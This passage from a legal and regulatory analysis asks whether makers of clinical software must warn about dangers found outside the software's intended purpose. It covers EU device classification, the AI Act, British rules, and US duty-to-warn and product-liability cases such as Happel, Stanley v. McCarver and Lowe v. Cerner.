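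Merely repeating the laboratory's flag probably doesn't count as a device function, because MDCG excludes software that only stores or transfers data. In a passage on laboratory systems, MDCG also excludes software that compares a result with limits the user has set, which might cover a hospital-configured potassium flag. But MDCG treats a module that generates alarms by analysing a patient's physiological parameters as a device, so the maker would be relying on a fairly narrow exclusion.

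MDCG's closest example to the haemorrhage detector is software that diagnoses acute stroke from images to guide treatment, which is class III. A product like Scaida only flags suspected bleeds for radiologists who read every scan anyway, so class IIb is easier to defend. A "possible mass" message would probably fall in class IIa or IIb and might not raise the product's class. The maker would still have to add tumours to the intended purpose and produce evidence that the software can find them.

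| Function | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| List of cholesterol drugs | Exempt if it meets the four criteria | Device, class IIa if the MDR applies |
| Repeated laboratory flag | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Potassium options list | Open | Device, class IIa or IIb (MDR) |
| "Treat now" potassium alarm | Device | Device, class III (MDR) or probably C (IVDR) |
| Suspected bleed | Device | Device, class IIb or III |
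| "Possible mass" | Probably needs new clearance | Needs a wider intended purpose and new evidence |

The incentive to leave out a potassium alarm is weaker in the EU than in the US. A European maker already has a quality system and a notified body because of its drug list, so the alarm adds less regulatory work. Urgent warnings still require more work than routine ones. When several rules or sub-rules cover one device, the strictest applies, so a single alarm could raise the whole product from class IIa to class III. The maker can limit this effect by building the alarm as a separate module, which MDCG guidance allows makers to classify individually. The maker must then define the module's boundary clearly and show that the combination is safe.

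### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the device rules. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the changes to Rule 11 were meant to align software classes better with clinical risk. The proposed rule would make class I the default and write into the law itself the distinction between software that drives clinical management and software that informs it.

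Lawyers disagree about whether this would lower any classes. Baker McKenzie expects lower classes for certain devices, including software (*The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025). Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. The draft's wording supports the second view because, as COCIR points out, it puts software for non-serious situations in class IIa, which leaves very little for class I to cover.

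COCIR also objects that makers can choose their device's class through wording, since one company can write "informs" where a competitor writes "drives". The criticism applies to hazard warnings too, because a maker could get a lower class by replacing "review urgently" with "consider reviewing", which would give the doctor a weaker message.

COCIR would replace the distinction with *healthcare professional oversight*. Software for critical situations would be class IIa if a professional reviews its output before anyone acts on it, and class III if not. A potassium warning to a doctor would then put the tool in no higher a class than the drug list does. COCIR represents companies that would benefit from lower classes, and its proposal depends on the doctor having time for a real review. FDA doubts that doctors have that time in urgent cases. COCIR does ask for oversight that is clinically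 meaningful and not a formality, but such a rule would need a test that can tell the two apart even on a night shift.

The proposal had not become law when the EU amended its AI legislation in July 2026.

### When false alarms keep turning out to be tumours

Suppose that over a year, hospitals tell the maker of a haemorrhage detector that 40 of its false alarms were tumours. Detecting tumours is outside the detector's intended purpose, but the maker now knows about these cases.

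Annex I of the MDR requires manufacturers to identify the known and foreseeable hazards associated with their device, and to control the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The misleading "bleed" label is a hazard of the device, because a radiologist who finds no blood may dismiss the mass too. The tumours are not hazards of the device, because the software didn't cause them. When the cholesterol tool reports nothing about potassium, any false reassurance this gives is also a hazard of that tool.

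Under the MDR, the maker must first reduce such risks through safe design as far as possible, then add protective measures where appropriate, such as alarms, and then provide safety information and training. It must also tell users about the risks that remain. A limitation notice is therefore not enough if a reasonable design change would work better. In the tumour case, the maker could state beside each flag that dense masses are a known cause of false alarms, so that the radiologist knows what else to look for, without claiming that the software detects tumours.

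Under the rules on *post-market surveillance*, the maker must keep collecting and analysing data after sale, and use it to update the risk assessment, the design and the instructions. For most devices this includes clinical follow-up, partly to look for systematic off-label use and check that the intended purpose is still correct. If surveillance reveals a need for corrective action, the maker must take it and inform the authorities. After the 40 reports, the maker would therefore have to investigate and probably change the instructions or the display, but no provision requires it to develop a tumour detector.

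Makers have a separate duty to report incidents, which depends on what went wrong. The MDR defines an incident to include malfunctions and inadequate information from the maker. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in health. Makers must normally report serious incidents within 15 days, within 10 if someone died or deteriorated unexpectedly, and within two if there is a serious threat to public health. If the misleading "bleed" label contributed to a missed tumour, the maker may well have to report it. The case for reporting is weaker for the cholesterol tool, because it worked as designed and the only plausible defect is a missing limitation notice.

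Makers must also report significant increases in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents. A low, steady rate of tumour cases since launch would not count as an increase, although the general surveillance duty would still cover it.

All these duties concern the product. Suppose the detector runs on the maker's server and gives tonight's scan a high tumour score that it doesn't display. The maker may have to study such scores and correct a misleading design, but the MDR does not require it to phone the hospital about tonight's patient. The maker can use a *field safety notice*, which informs users of a corrective action, to ask hospitals to re-examine earlier patients. This is the closest equivalent to an individual warning, but it is issued because of a problem with the device and may arrive months later. Whether the patient could claim compensation depends on national law and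 the EU Product Liability Directive.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, which under Rule 11 means class IIa and above. A haemorrhage detector trained on scans counts as an AI system under the Act, but a fixed potassium cut-off set by a programmer probably does not.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use or misuse could create risks to health. The tendency to label tumours as bleeds seems to belong in those instructions. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limitations, interpreting its output and overriding it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight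 to competent staff and tell the provider if use according to the instructions may present a risk. These provisions strengthen the case for limitation notices and for reporting unexpected findings to the provider, but they do not require the system to look for other diseases.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives makers more time to prepare. It moved the start of the high-risk requirements for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation's December 2027 date applies to other high-risk uses, such as those in employment and education.

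Systems already on the market by August 2028 come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An older bleed detector could therefore stay exempt until its maker adds a tumour message, which gives a company that sells mainly to private hospitals another reason not to add one.

The overlap between the two laws is still unsettled. Medical Device Network reported that Parliament voted in March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, but the final Omnibus moved only machinery. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's proposal on device rules would make the same move for devices, and the AI Act would then apply to them only to a limited extent. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law already provides equivalent protection,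 and requires it to publish guidelines by August 2027 on avoiding duplication.

### Britain

Great Britain did not adopt the MDR, although Northern Ireland follows it. In June 2026, NHS guidance still referred developers to the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Those regulations derive from older EU directives that had no Rule 11, so some software falls in a lower class than it would in the EU. In 2022 the government announced plans to bring software classes closer to the international risk categories. Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices, so a maker that sells in both markets may already have met the European standard.

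In *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats an inadequately defined purpose as a potential serious failure to meet device requirements. The MHRA also interprets the purpose broadly and as an objective observer would, according to the NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices*. A British maker would thus struggle to rely on a disclaimer that contradicts its own product description, as some of the European intended-use statements did. The NHS guidance also warns that changing a product to meet customers' needs may turn it into a device. A maker that adds a potassium alarm at a hospital's request could easily do this.

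Since June 2025, makers selling in Great Britain have also had stricter surveillance duties, including a 15-day deadline for reporting most serious incidents. As in the EU, these reports go to the regulator.

The NHS in England adds two clinical safety standards, which apply to health IT whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy the software. Both require a hazard log, a safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. False reassurance about blood results is an obvious hazard for the maker of the cholesterol tool to log.

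DCB0160 covers how a particular hospital uses the software, which device law largely leaves alone. The trust must assess the tool within its own systems, including what happens when a laboratory result goes unacknowledged. It might decide that the laboratory should phone the ward, or that the main patient record system should alert staff, and leave the cholesterol tool unchanged. A trust that runs a bleed detector can likewise decide in advance who follows up when the detector flags something that turns out to be a tumour.

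## When someone given a narrow task must speak up: the legal precedents

Device regulators supervise products, so a patient who wants compensation because nobody mentioned a potassium level of 6.9 mmol/L has to go to court, usually with a negligence claim. The patient must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. Duty is the hardest of these to prove when the tool has a limited purpose.

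American courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades in cases about people with narrow jobs. The most useful cases concern pharmacists filling prescriptions and a radiologist whom a company hired to look for tuberculosis. All of them come from state courts, whose rulings do not bind courts in other states.

### No general duty to rescue

Under the common law, a person who sees a stranger in danger usually has no legal duty to help, even if helping would be easy. Suppose a passenger finds a stranger's blood test on a train and realises that the potassium level could be fatal. The passenger ordinarily has no legal duty to phone the hospital, though they may have a moral one.

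One exception applies to people who *created the risk*. Tobriner (1976), in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, described a general duty of care to anyone the defendant's own conduct foreseeably endangers. Another exception applies to people in a *special relationship*, such as a doctor and a patient.

The most important exception here is the *voluntary undertaking*. Someone who takes on a protective task they could have declined must do it with reasonable care. Courts often take the details of this rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under section 324A, a person who provides a service to one party that protects another can be liable to the protected party if carelessness increases the risk of harm, or if the protected party relied on the service.

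The doctor who opens the cholesterol tool already has a special relationship with the patient. The tool's maker normally doesn't, and the maker did not cause the patient's high potassium. A claim against the maker would therefore have to rest on what it undertook to do, or on the argument that the lack of a warning misled the doctor into thinking someone had checked the potassium. The haemorrhage detector's maker is more exposed to the argument that it created a risk, because its software's "bleed" label was misleading.

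### Why *Tarasoff* is a weak fit

Most people associate the duty to warn with *Tarasoff*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him when he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

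Tobriner held that the facts Tarasoff's parents alleged were enough for them to sue the therapists for failing to warn. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 US states that now require therapists to warn or protect, and 17 more that permit it.

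*Tarasoff* is hard to apply to clinical software because the danger in that case came from the patient and threatened somebody else. Much of the opinion explains how a relationship with one person can create a duty to another, and why the victim's safety can outweigh the patient's confidentiality. With the potassium result, the patient is in danger, and a message to the treating doctor breaches no confidence, so a doctor or hospital that ignores the result can't use those difficulties as a defence. But *Tarasoff* doesn't help much against the tool's maker, because the therapists' duty came from a relationship that the maker lacks.

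The part of the ruling about the police is more relevant to the maker than the part about the therapists. The officers had met Poddar and knew that a therapist wanted him confined. The court still found no basis for a duty, because knowing about a danger was not enough without a relationship that would create one, and the parents had alleged no such relationship.

Tobriner also addressed false alarms. The American Psychiatric Association and other professional groups told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. Tobriner replied that therapists need only use the skill usual in their profession, and that the risk of unnecessary warnings was "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. So a court might not excuse silence about a tumour signal just because such signals are often wrong. However, a therapist rarely has to give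 such a warning, while a detector that reads every head scan could give several a day. Lior raises the same concern about AI companies, which have millions of users, far more than a therapist has patients.

### Pharmacists who knew, promised or half-warned

A pharmacist's core task is to dispense correctly what the doctor ordered. Under the *learned intermediary doctrine*, the maker of a prescription drug warns the doctor, and the doctor decides what to tell the patient. Many US courts have extended this doctrine to pharmacies, reasoning that the doctor, unlike the pharmacist, knows the patient's medical history. These courts generally conclude that a pharmacist has no duty to warn about side effects.

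In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court made an exception for a pharmacy that already had the relevant facts. Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin, ibuprofen and acetaminophen (paracetamol). She had used a Wal-Mart pharmacy about six times, and each time the staff asked about her allergies and kept the information in the pharmacy's computer. In August 1993 her doctor phoned in a prescription for Toradol, a painkiller that people with an aspirin allergy should not take. According to the pharmacy's manager, the pharmacist could have filled the prescription only by entering a code to override the computer. Nobody warned Happel or her doctor. Within 40 minutes of the first dose she had trouble breathing, and emergency room staff found she was in anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction.

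The court considered how foreseeable and how likely the injury was, how hard it would have been to prevent, and what would follow from imposing a duty. Wal-Mart did not dispute that it knew about the allergies and the danger of the drug. A phone call to the doctor would have been enough, and one pharmacist testified that she already made such calls once or twice a month. The warning did not require medical judgement either. Earlier Illinois cases had refused to make pharmacists warn about excessive doses, because a dose that is too high for one patient may be right for another. A *contraindication* is simpler, since it means the patient should not have the drug.

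Wal-Mart objected that a duty based on knowledge would discourage pharmacies from asking about allergies at all. The court answered that a pharmacy can have no reason to ask except to act on the answer, and that customers who are asked come to rely on it to do so. The court then adopted a narrow rule that a pharmacy must warn either the patient or the doctor if it has information about the patient's allergies and knows that the prescribed drug is contraindicated for that patient. It left for trial whether Wal-Mart had breached that duty.

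*Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc* (Jansen, 1996) dealt with a computer alert that the pharmacist never saw. Robert Baker took Parnate, an antidepressant that can cause severe complications in combination with certain other drugs. Arbor Drugs filled his Parnate prescription and, eleven days later, a prescription for Tavist-D, a decongestant. The pharmacy's computer detected the interaction, and the letter "I" appeared beside the price on the label. The pharmacist testified that she knew the two drugs were incompatible and would have refused to dispense Tavist-D, but she hadn't seen the alert, probably because a technician had overridden it. Baker took both drugs and had a stroke.

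Michigan pharmacists had no general duty to monitor what their customers took. But Arbor had advertised to customers that its computer made the pharmacist aware of possible drug interactions. The Michigan Court of Appeals held that by introducing and advertising the system, Arbor had voluntarily assumed a duty to use it with due care. The system was new and staff were still testing it, but this didn't help Arbor. The court cited this as evidence for a separate fraud claim, because Arbor had advertised the system anyway.

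In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (Cowin, 2002), the court considered how far such an undertaking extends when a pharmacy has warned about some side effects and not others. Robert Cottam was taking Trazodone, an antidepressant that can cause priapism, an erection that does not subside. He testified that CVS gave him only a short computer-generated sheet, which mentioned drowsiness and several rarer problems but not priapism. Company policy called for a longer sheet that did mention painful erections, and the pharmacist testified that she had supplied it. Cottam waited about 30 hours to seek help, though ideally he should have done so within six, and emergency surgery left him permanently impotent. The jury put 51% of the fault on CVS and awarded him $357,000 after a reduction for his own share.

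The Massachusetts high court upheld the award. It agreed that pharmacies have no general duty to warn about side effects, but held that if a pharmacy gives a patient what could reasonably be taken for a complete list, the list must be complete. A single label such as "Take with Food" creates no such duty, because nobody would mistake it for a full account of the risks. The court did not want to punish people for taking a precaution. It cited an earlier case in which a business had hired an officer to direct pedestrians across a highway. The business had taken on only "one specific task", and did not also have to install a traffic light or build a footbridge.

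Most later rulings have kept these exceptions narrow. HarrisMartin's *Pharmacies Not Liable for Failure to Warn Patient* (2016) reports on an Illinois case about a patient who died after receiving allegedly excessive methadone prescriptions. The two pharmacies had access to his prescription history, but the appeals court held that the state's drug law did not require them to monitor it for abnormal quantities. National Law Review's *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn* describes another Illinois case, about a drug taken for too long, in which the appeals court distinguished *Happel* because the pharmacy there had actual knowledge of the allergies. In Michigan, the general rule against liability still applied after *Baker*. Judge Tukel followed it in 2018, while arguing that new legislation had made some of the reasons for it outdated.

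Massachusetts has gone a little further. In *Correa v. Schoeck*, a 2016 Superior Court case, the plaintiff argued that Walgreens had promised to contact a customer's doctor and knew she was in danger without her seizure medicine, which required the doctor to complete an authorisation form. In 2018, the state's highest court built on Cowin's remark that a pharmacist with "specific knowledge" of a danger to one customer might have to act. Even so, as National Law Review explains, the pharmacy only had to take reasonable steps to tell the patient and the doctor about the form, and did not have to pursue the doctor for a reply.

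### The radiologist who was looking for tuberculosis

Dr Robert McCarver is the closest human counterpart to a haemorrhage detector that finds a tumour. A nursing employer hired an X-ray company to screen a job applicant, the nurse Christine Stanley, for tuberculosis, and the company paid McCarver to read her chest X-ray. He had no contact with Stanley and did not consider her his patient. He reported a small nodule and a patchy area in the lung to the X-ray company, which forwarded his report to the employer. The employer's policy was to tell applicants their results within 72 hours, but it apparently never told Stanley. About ten months later, doctors diagnosed her with lung cancer.

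Berch (2004), in *Stanley v. McCarver*, held for the Arizona Supreme Court that a radiologist owed Stanley a duty of reasonable care even though they had no ordinary doctor-patient relationship. He had agreed, for payment, to read her X-ray, and his training let him see a possible danger that she could not. An examinee expects the doctor to warn of a serious abnormality. Berch saw no public benefit in encouraging a doctor who knows of one to keep quiet.

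The court distinguished McCarver's duty to look for abnormalities from his duty to report them. He was hired to rule out tuberculosis, and nothing in the record showed that he had agreed to diagnose anything else, but he had to act reasonably on the abnormalities he did observe. He did not necessarily have to contact Stanley directly. A jury could find that sending the report to the X-ray company was enough, considering whether she had her own doctor, whether McCarver could have found her and what limits his contract set. Berch also suggested that doctors could ask people to agree in advance that the results would go only to the employer.

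Chief Justice Jones dissented, arguing that McCarver had only helped an employer with a hiring decision and that neither Stanley's expectations nor a moral obligation could create a legal duty. The majority agreed with him that being able to prevent harm is not enough by itself. It based McCarver's duty on the combination of his undertaking, his special skill, his knowledge of the abnormality and Stanley's reasonable expectations.

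A court might reason somewhat differently today. Berch gave some weight to what McCarver should have anticipated, but Arizona courts can no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, according to a guide by the law firm JSH (2025).

Berch also declined to base the duty on the medical profession's ethical standards, which can only help to show what a careful doctor would have done. The ACR warns against using its guidance on imaging AI to set a legal standard of care, but a plaintiff's lawyer could still try to cite it as evidence of good practice.

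### Applying the cases to software

No court appears to have applied any of these rulings to a danger that clinical software detected outside its scope. They are therefore relevant here only by analogy, and a judge might not accept the analogy.

The courts in *Happel* and *Stanley* relied mainly on the defendant's actual knowledge of a danger to a particular patient. A doctor who sees the potassium result on the screen has that knowledge, but staff at the company that makes the cholesterol tool don't, unless they are looking at that patient's record. The tumour signal is less certain, but McCarver didn't know that the nodule was cancer either. An uncertain finding can still require a response, though the radiologist may only need to look at the scan again.

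*Ease of warning* favours a duty more strongly for clinicians than for the tools' makers. The pharmacist in *Happel* already had the information and a telephone, so she could have warned the doctor. A doctor or nurse who has already seen either tool's message could also warn with a phone call. Before either tool could display even a one-line warning, its maker would have to build and test a new function, and perhaps get FDA clearance for it.

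The Illinois court's distinction between contraindications and doses also helps here. A potassium of 6.9, once confirmed, is close to a contraindication. Interpreting a tumour score takes the kind of medical judgement the court did not want to demand of pharmacists.

*Reliance* is harder to show. Happel had answered questions about her allergies, and Baker's widow testified that she liked having the couple's records on the pharmacy's computer, but a patient whose doctor uses a cholesterol tool has probably never heard of it. The patient's lawyer would have to argue that the doctor relied on the tool, and the maker would reply that a trained professional can read the notice "This tool does not check potassium." The employer's 72-hour policy in *Stanley* is a better comparison. Berch noted that when Stanley heard nothing, she might reasonably have assumed that the X-ray showed no threat to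 her health. If a hospital tells its doctors that software screens every blood result, they may likewise assume that an empty screen means the results show no threat.

The last factor, *what the defendant had promised*, is the one most within a maker's control. A company that offers only a list of cholesterol drugs has taken on "one specific task". If the company states in its brochure that the product checks the whole record for dangers, its position becomes more like that of Arbor Drugs. One clearly labelled potassium warning resembles the single sticker on a bottle, but a panel headed "Safety alerts" that covers six blood tests is more like the CVS sheet, and a doctor might take it for a complete list. A limitation notice would help the maker if it appeared in the panel, but might not if it appeared only in the manual, because Cowin considered everything the pharmacy had communicated and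 what the patient reasonably understood from it.

The strength of the case also depends on what the software did with the signal:

| What the software did | Closest ruling | Case for a duty to warn this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Received the potassium result and discarded it | Pharmacies with access to a methadone history (HarrisMartin) | Weak, unless someone promised a check |
| Calculated a tumour score and hid it | None is close | Unsettled |
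| Recorded "possible mass" where staff could read it | Overridden drug alert (Jansen) and reported lung nodule (Berch) | Strongest, mainly against the hospital and radiologist |

When the potassium value only passes through the cholesterol tool, the methadone ruling and Berch's point that McCarver had not undertaken to diagnose other diseases weigh against a claim that the maker should have examined the value. The remaining complaint, about the tool's design, belongs to product liability.

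The hidden tumour score has no good human equivalent. If McCarver had noticed the nodule and left it out because his contract mentioned only tuberculosis, his position would have been much worse. A company that hides a score can say that it never observed a tumour, only a number of unknown meaning. That defence is respectable if true, but it would be much weaker if the company's own tests had shown that high scores usually meant tumours.

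The precedents apply most easily when the software reports an explicit finding. *Stanley* does not support a radiologist who sees the software's report of a "possible mass" and says nothing because the software is only for bleeding. The radiologist undertook to read the whole scan, and the limits of the software's clearance do not reduce that duty.

### Whose knowledge is an unread signal?

Software doesn't know anything, and it can't owe a duty or be sued because it is not a person in law. A duty can still exist, but it must belong to a person or an organisation. In *Baker*, the judges had no need to ask whether the computer knew about the interaction. They asked what Arbor Drugs had undertaken to do with its computer, and the company's duty followed from its own conduct.

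The objection is stronger when a duty depends on knowledge, as it did in *Happel*. Organisations ordinarily learn things through the people who work for them, so if the haemorrhage detector writes "possible mass" to a file that no one opens, it is hard to identify anyone who knew about the finding.

Neither pharmacy case settles whether a company is treated as knowing about a danger that only its computer has detected. Wal-Mart's awareness was undisputed, so the Illinois Supreme Court did not have to decide whether allergy data in a computer counts as the company's knowledge. At Arbor Drugs, a technician had probably overridden the alert, which suggests that at least one employee had the chance to read it. A signal that no one has seen is further from the facts of both cases.

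Courts can sometimes take that step through *constructive knowledge*, which is what a defendant ought to have known. The Illinois court quoted an older formula that covers knowledge "actual or constructive", and the duty in *Tarasoff* extends to therapists who should have recognised the danger. Where the signal appears therefore matters a great deal. If "possible mass" appears in a results panel that radiologists use for every scan, the hospital will struggle to argue that it had no reason to know. If it appears in a technical log on the maker's server, which engineers open only when something breaks, the maker can fairly say that nobody was responsible for reading it that night.

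A hospital that runs a detector over 10,000 old scans for research may end up with a list of possible tumours, linked to named patients, that nobody has reviewed. The Emory group that thought reviewing every such finding might be impractical warned in ACR Bulletin that these matters would eventually become medicolegal questions. Once a researcher reads a name on the list, the hospital has something much closer to the specific knowledge that Cowin described.

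A duty that depends on knowledge also gives companies a reason to avoid knowing. Wal-Mart made this argument about allergies, and Lior worries that an overly broad duty would lead AI companies to stop monitoring their users. She expects courts to reject wilful blindness where there is clear evidence of serious harm.

The Illinois court's answer to Wal-Mart may not work as well for software. Customers would notice if a pharmacy stopped asking about allergies, but no doctor would notice if the maker of a cholesterol tool stopped requesting potassium values, because the tool never used them. The maker would then have no data about the danger and a stronger defence, while the patient would be no safer. A duty based on what the company promised avoids this problem, because the company would still be bound by its advertising after it stopped collecting the data.

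### The first lawsuits over flagged conversations

Courts are already considering whether a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot must warn someone after its systems flag a dangerous user. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young woman in British Columbia. According to Lior, the company considered telling the authorities but decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself.

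Victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, their families and the province of British Columbia sued OpenAI. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). In December 2026 OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). It has also sought dismissal of a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In another case, a woman says that OpenAI flagged and deactivated her stalker's account but never warned the people named in his chats (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of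 Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*).

In these suits the user threatened other people, so *Tarasoff* fits them better than it fits a blood test. *Gavalas v. Google*, which Lior also discusses, is closer to the clinical problem because the person in danger was the user. A father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini encouraged his son to kill himself, and that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks without anyone restricting it. If the case gets far enough, a court may have to decide whether Google knew what its systems had flagged.

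A ruling against either company would make it easier to argue that an automated flag can put an organisation on notice. It would be harder to apply to a hospital, because a chatbot company may be the only party that has seen the warning signs. A patient with a potassium of 6.9 already has a doctor, a laboratory and a hospital with duties of their own, and the maker of the cholesterol tool will argue that they were responsible.

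## When the software maker is liable for a missing warning

Suppose the patient with a potassium level of 6.9 mmol/L has a cardiac arrest and sues the maker of the cholesterol tool. The patient's lawyer could complain that the maker never told doctors that the tool ignores potassium, and also that the tool should have flagged the result.

In US product liability law, which covers injuries from defective products, only the first complaint is a *failure-to-warn* claim, though both sound like one. Such a claim concerns dangers in the product, and here the danger is that a doctor will wrongly assume the tool screens every blood test. The complaint about the missing flag is a *design-defect* claim, because the high potassium was a danger in the patient and a tool that doesn't mention it lacks a feature. The maker could have met the first complaint by displaying the sentence "This tool does not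 check potassium," but to meet the second it would have had to build and test an alarm.

### What the patient has to prove

State law governs both claims, and the details vary by state. *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, sets out Virginia's rules. To prove failure to warn, the plaintiff must show that the maker knew or had reason to know that its product was likely to be dangerous when used as intended, that it did not take reasonable care to warn users, and that this failure caused the injury. A maker has no duty to warn of a danger that was or should have been obvious to the user.

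The maker of the cholesterol tool would rely heavily on that exception, because few doctors would expect a list of cholesterol drugs to cover potassium. The patient's case is stronger if the tool displays other blood results under a heading such as "Safety alerts". Even then, the doctor would have to testify convincingly that a notice would have led them to check the potassium elsewhere. If the doctor admits they never read such notices, the claim probably fails on causation.

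For the design claim, the legal scholars Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, expect courts to apply a *risk-utility test* to complex clinical software. The test usually requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed when the maker sold the product. In a 2024 surgical mesh case, a federal appeals court applying West Virginia law held that the alternative must be feasible and substantially reduce the risk of the plaintiff's injury, but need not eliminate it, according to McGuireWoods' *Decisions in Pelvic Mesh Suit Clarify West Virginia Products Liability Law*.

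A potassium alarm is clearly feasible, since it needs little more than a simple cut-off. It is harder to say whether it is a *reasonable* alternative. The maker would point to false alarms from damaged blood samples, the cost of device regulation and the dozens of other results the software would then have to check. The patient would also have to show that someone would have seen the alarm and acted in time.

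| | Undisclosed limit | Missing hazard warning |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Nobody told the doctor that the tool ignores potassium | The tool should have flagged the 6.9 |
| Type of claim | Failure to warn | Design defect |
| What the maker could have done | Added a limitation notice | Added a potassium check |
| Causation | The doctor would have looked elsewhere | The alarm would have led to treatment in time |
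| Maker's best reply | The limit was obvious | The check was outside the tool's purpose, or would have done more harm than good |

### The order that started the next morning

*Lowe v. Cerner* shows how the two claims can work together. Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea, had his gall bladder removed at a Virginia hospital on 5 April 2016. His surgeon, Alexandria Booth, wanted his blood oxygen monitored continuously overnight, with an alarm that would wake him and alert staff if the level fell. She entered the order in Cerner's software at 4:34 pm, choosing "daily" and "once" from two menus.

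Choosing "once" triggered a start time of 10 am the next day, a default that the hospital had based on when its pharmacy filled orders. But the order screen still showed 4:34 pm, and Cerner had built that display so that the hospital couldn't change it. The true start time appeared on another screen, in the last of 30 orders. Booth would have had to scroll to see the details of most of them, but the software let her sign them all at once. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen that night. Booth found him unresponsive at about 10:30 the next morning, and he was left with brain damage.

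Taylor's grandmother settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, then sued Cerner for $50 million. The district court ruled for Cerner without a trial, but the Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling, two to one, and sent both claims back for trial. On the design claim, the majority held that a jury could find that the screens breached industry usability standards, even though Cerner's software had a government safety certification. It also gave weight to Booth's experience with a competitor's software, which had not caused her this problem.

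The main evidence on the failure to warn was a single complaint from 2009. A doctor at another hospital had reported that Cerner's software overrode the start time for a medicine, so the patient did not receive it until the next day. Cerner responded by showing the actual start time in a brighter colour at that hospital. The complaint didn't mention any injury, but the majority held that it was enough to put Cerner on notice of the danger.

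Cerner blamed the hospital's default setting, Booth's failure to read the list and the nurses who missed a check of Taylor's vital signs at around 9 am. The majority replied that under Virginia law an injury can have several legal causes, and Taylor's grandmother needed to show only that Cerner's negligence was one of them. To avoid liability on this ground, Cerner would have to prove that somebody else's negligence was the sole cause.

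Judge Wilkinson dissented. He called this a "many hands" case in which the maker's part was remote, and pointed out that hospital staff had used the software for six years without mishap. He also worried that such suits would keep useful products off the market. The six-year record is limited evidence of safety, since a wrong start time usually harms nobody and staff may never report it. But he was right that the hospital had several chances to catch the error.

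The ruling isn't binding precedent, and the judges decided only that a jury should hear the case. It is also an imperfect guide to the cholesterol tool, because Cerner's software displayed misleading information about the order it was handling, while the cholesterol tool displays nothing false about potassium. The haemorrhage detector that labels a tumour as a bleed is more like Cerner's software. If hospitals had told the detector's maker about 40 such tumours, it would have had far more notice than Cerner got from one complaint.

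The causation ruling helps the potassium patient most. Under Virginia's rule, the maker could not avoid liability merely by showing that the laboratory forgot to phone or that the doctor overlooked the result. The patient would first have to prove a defect, however.

### Did a licence save HeartWise?

Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer of a heart-screening tool avoided liability for a death in Alabama because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia) shows that this is only partly correct.

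Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went for a heart check in August 2015. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic used a programme of up to 31 tests licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to HeartWise in Texas, whose staff entered them into software that marked each result as normal or abnormal. The ultrasound test covered only the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. HeartWise apparently never received the images, and one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died.

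The report listed his ultrasound measurements as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner in effect gave him a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later, and a private autopsy attributed the death to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

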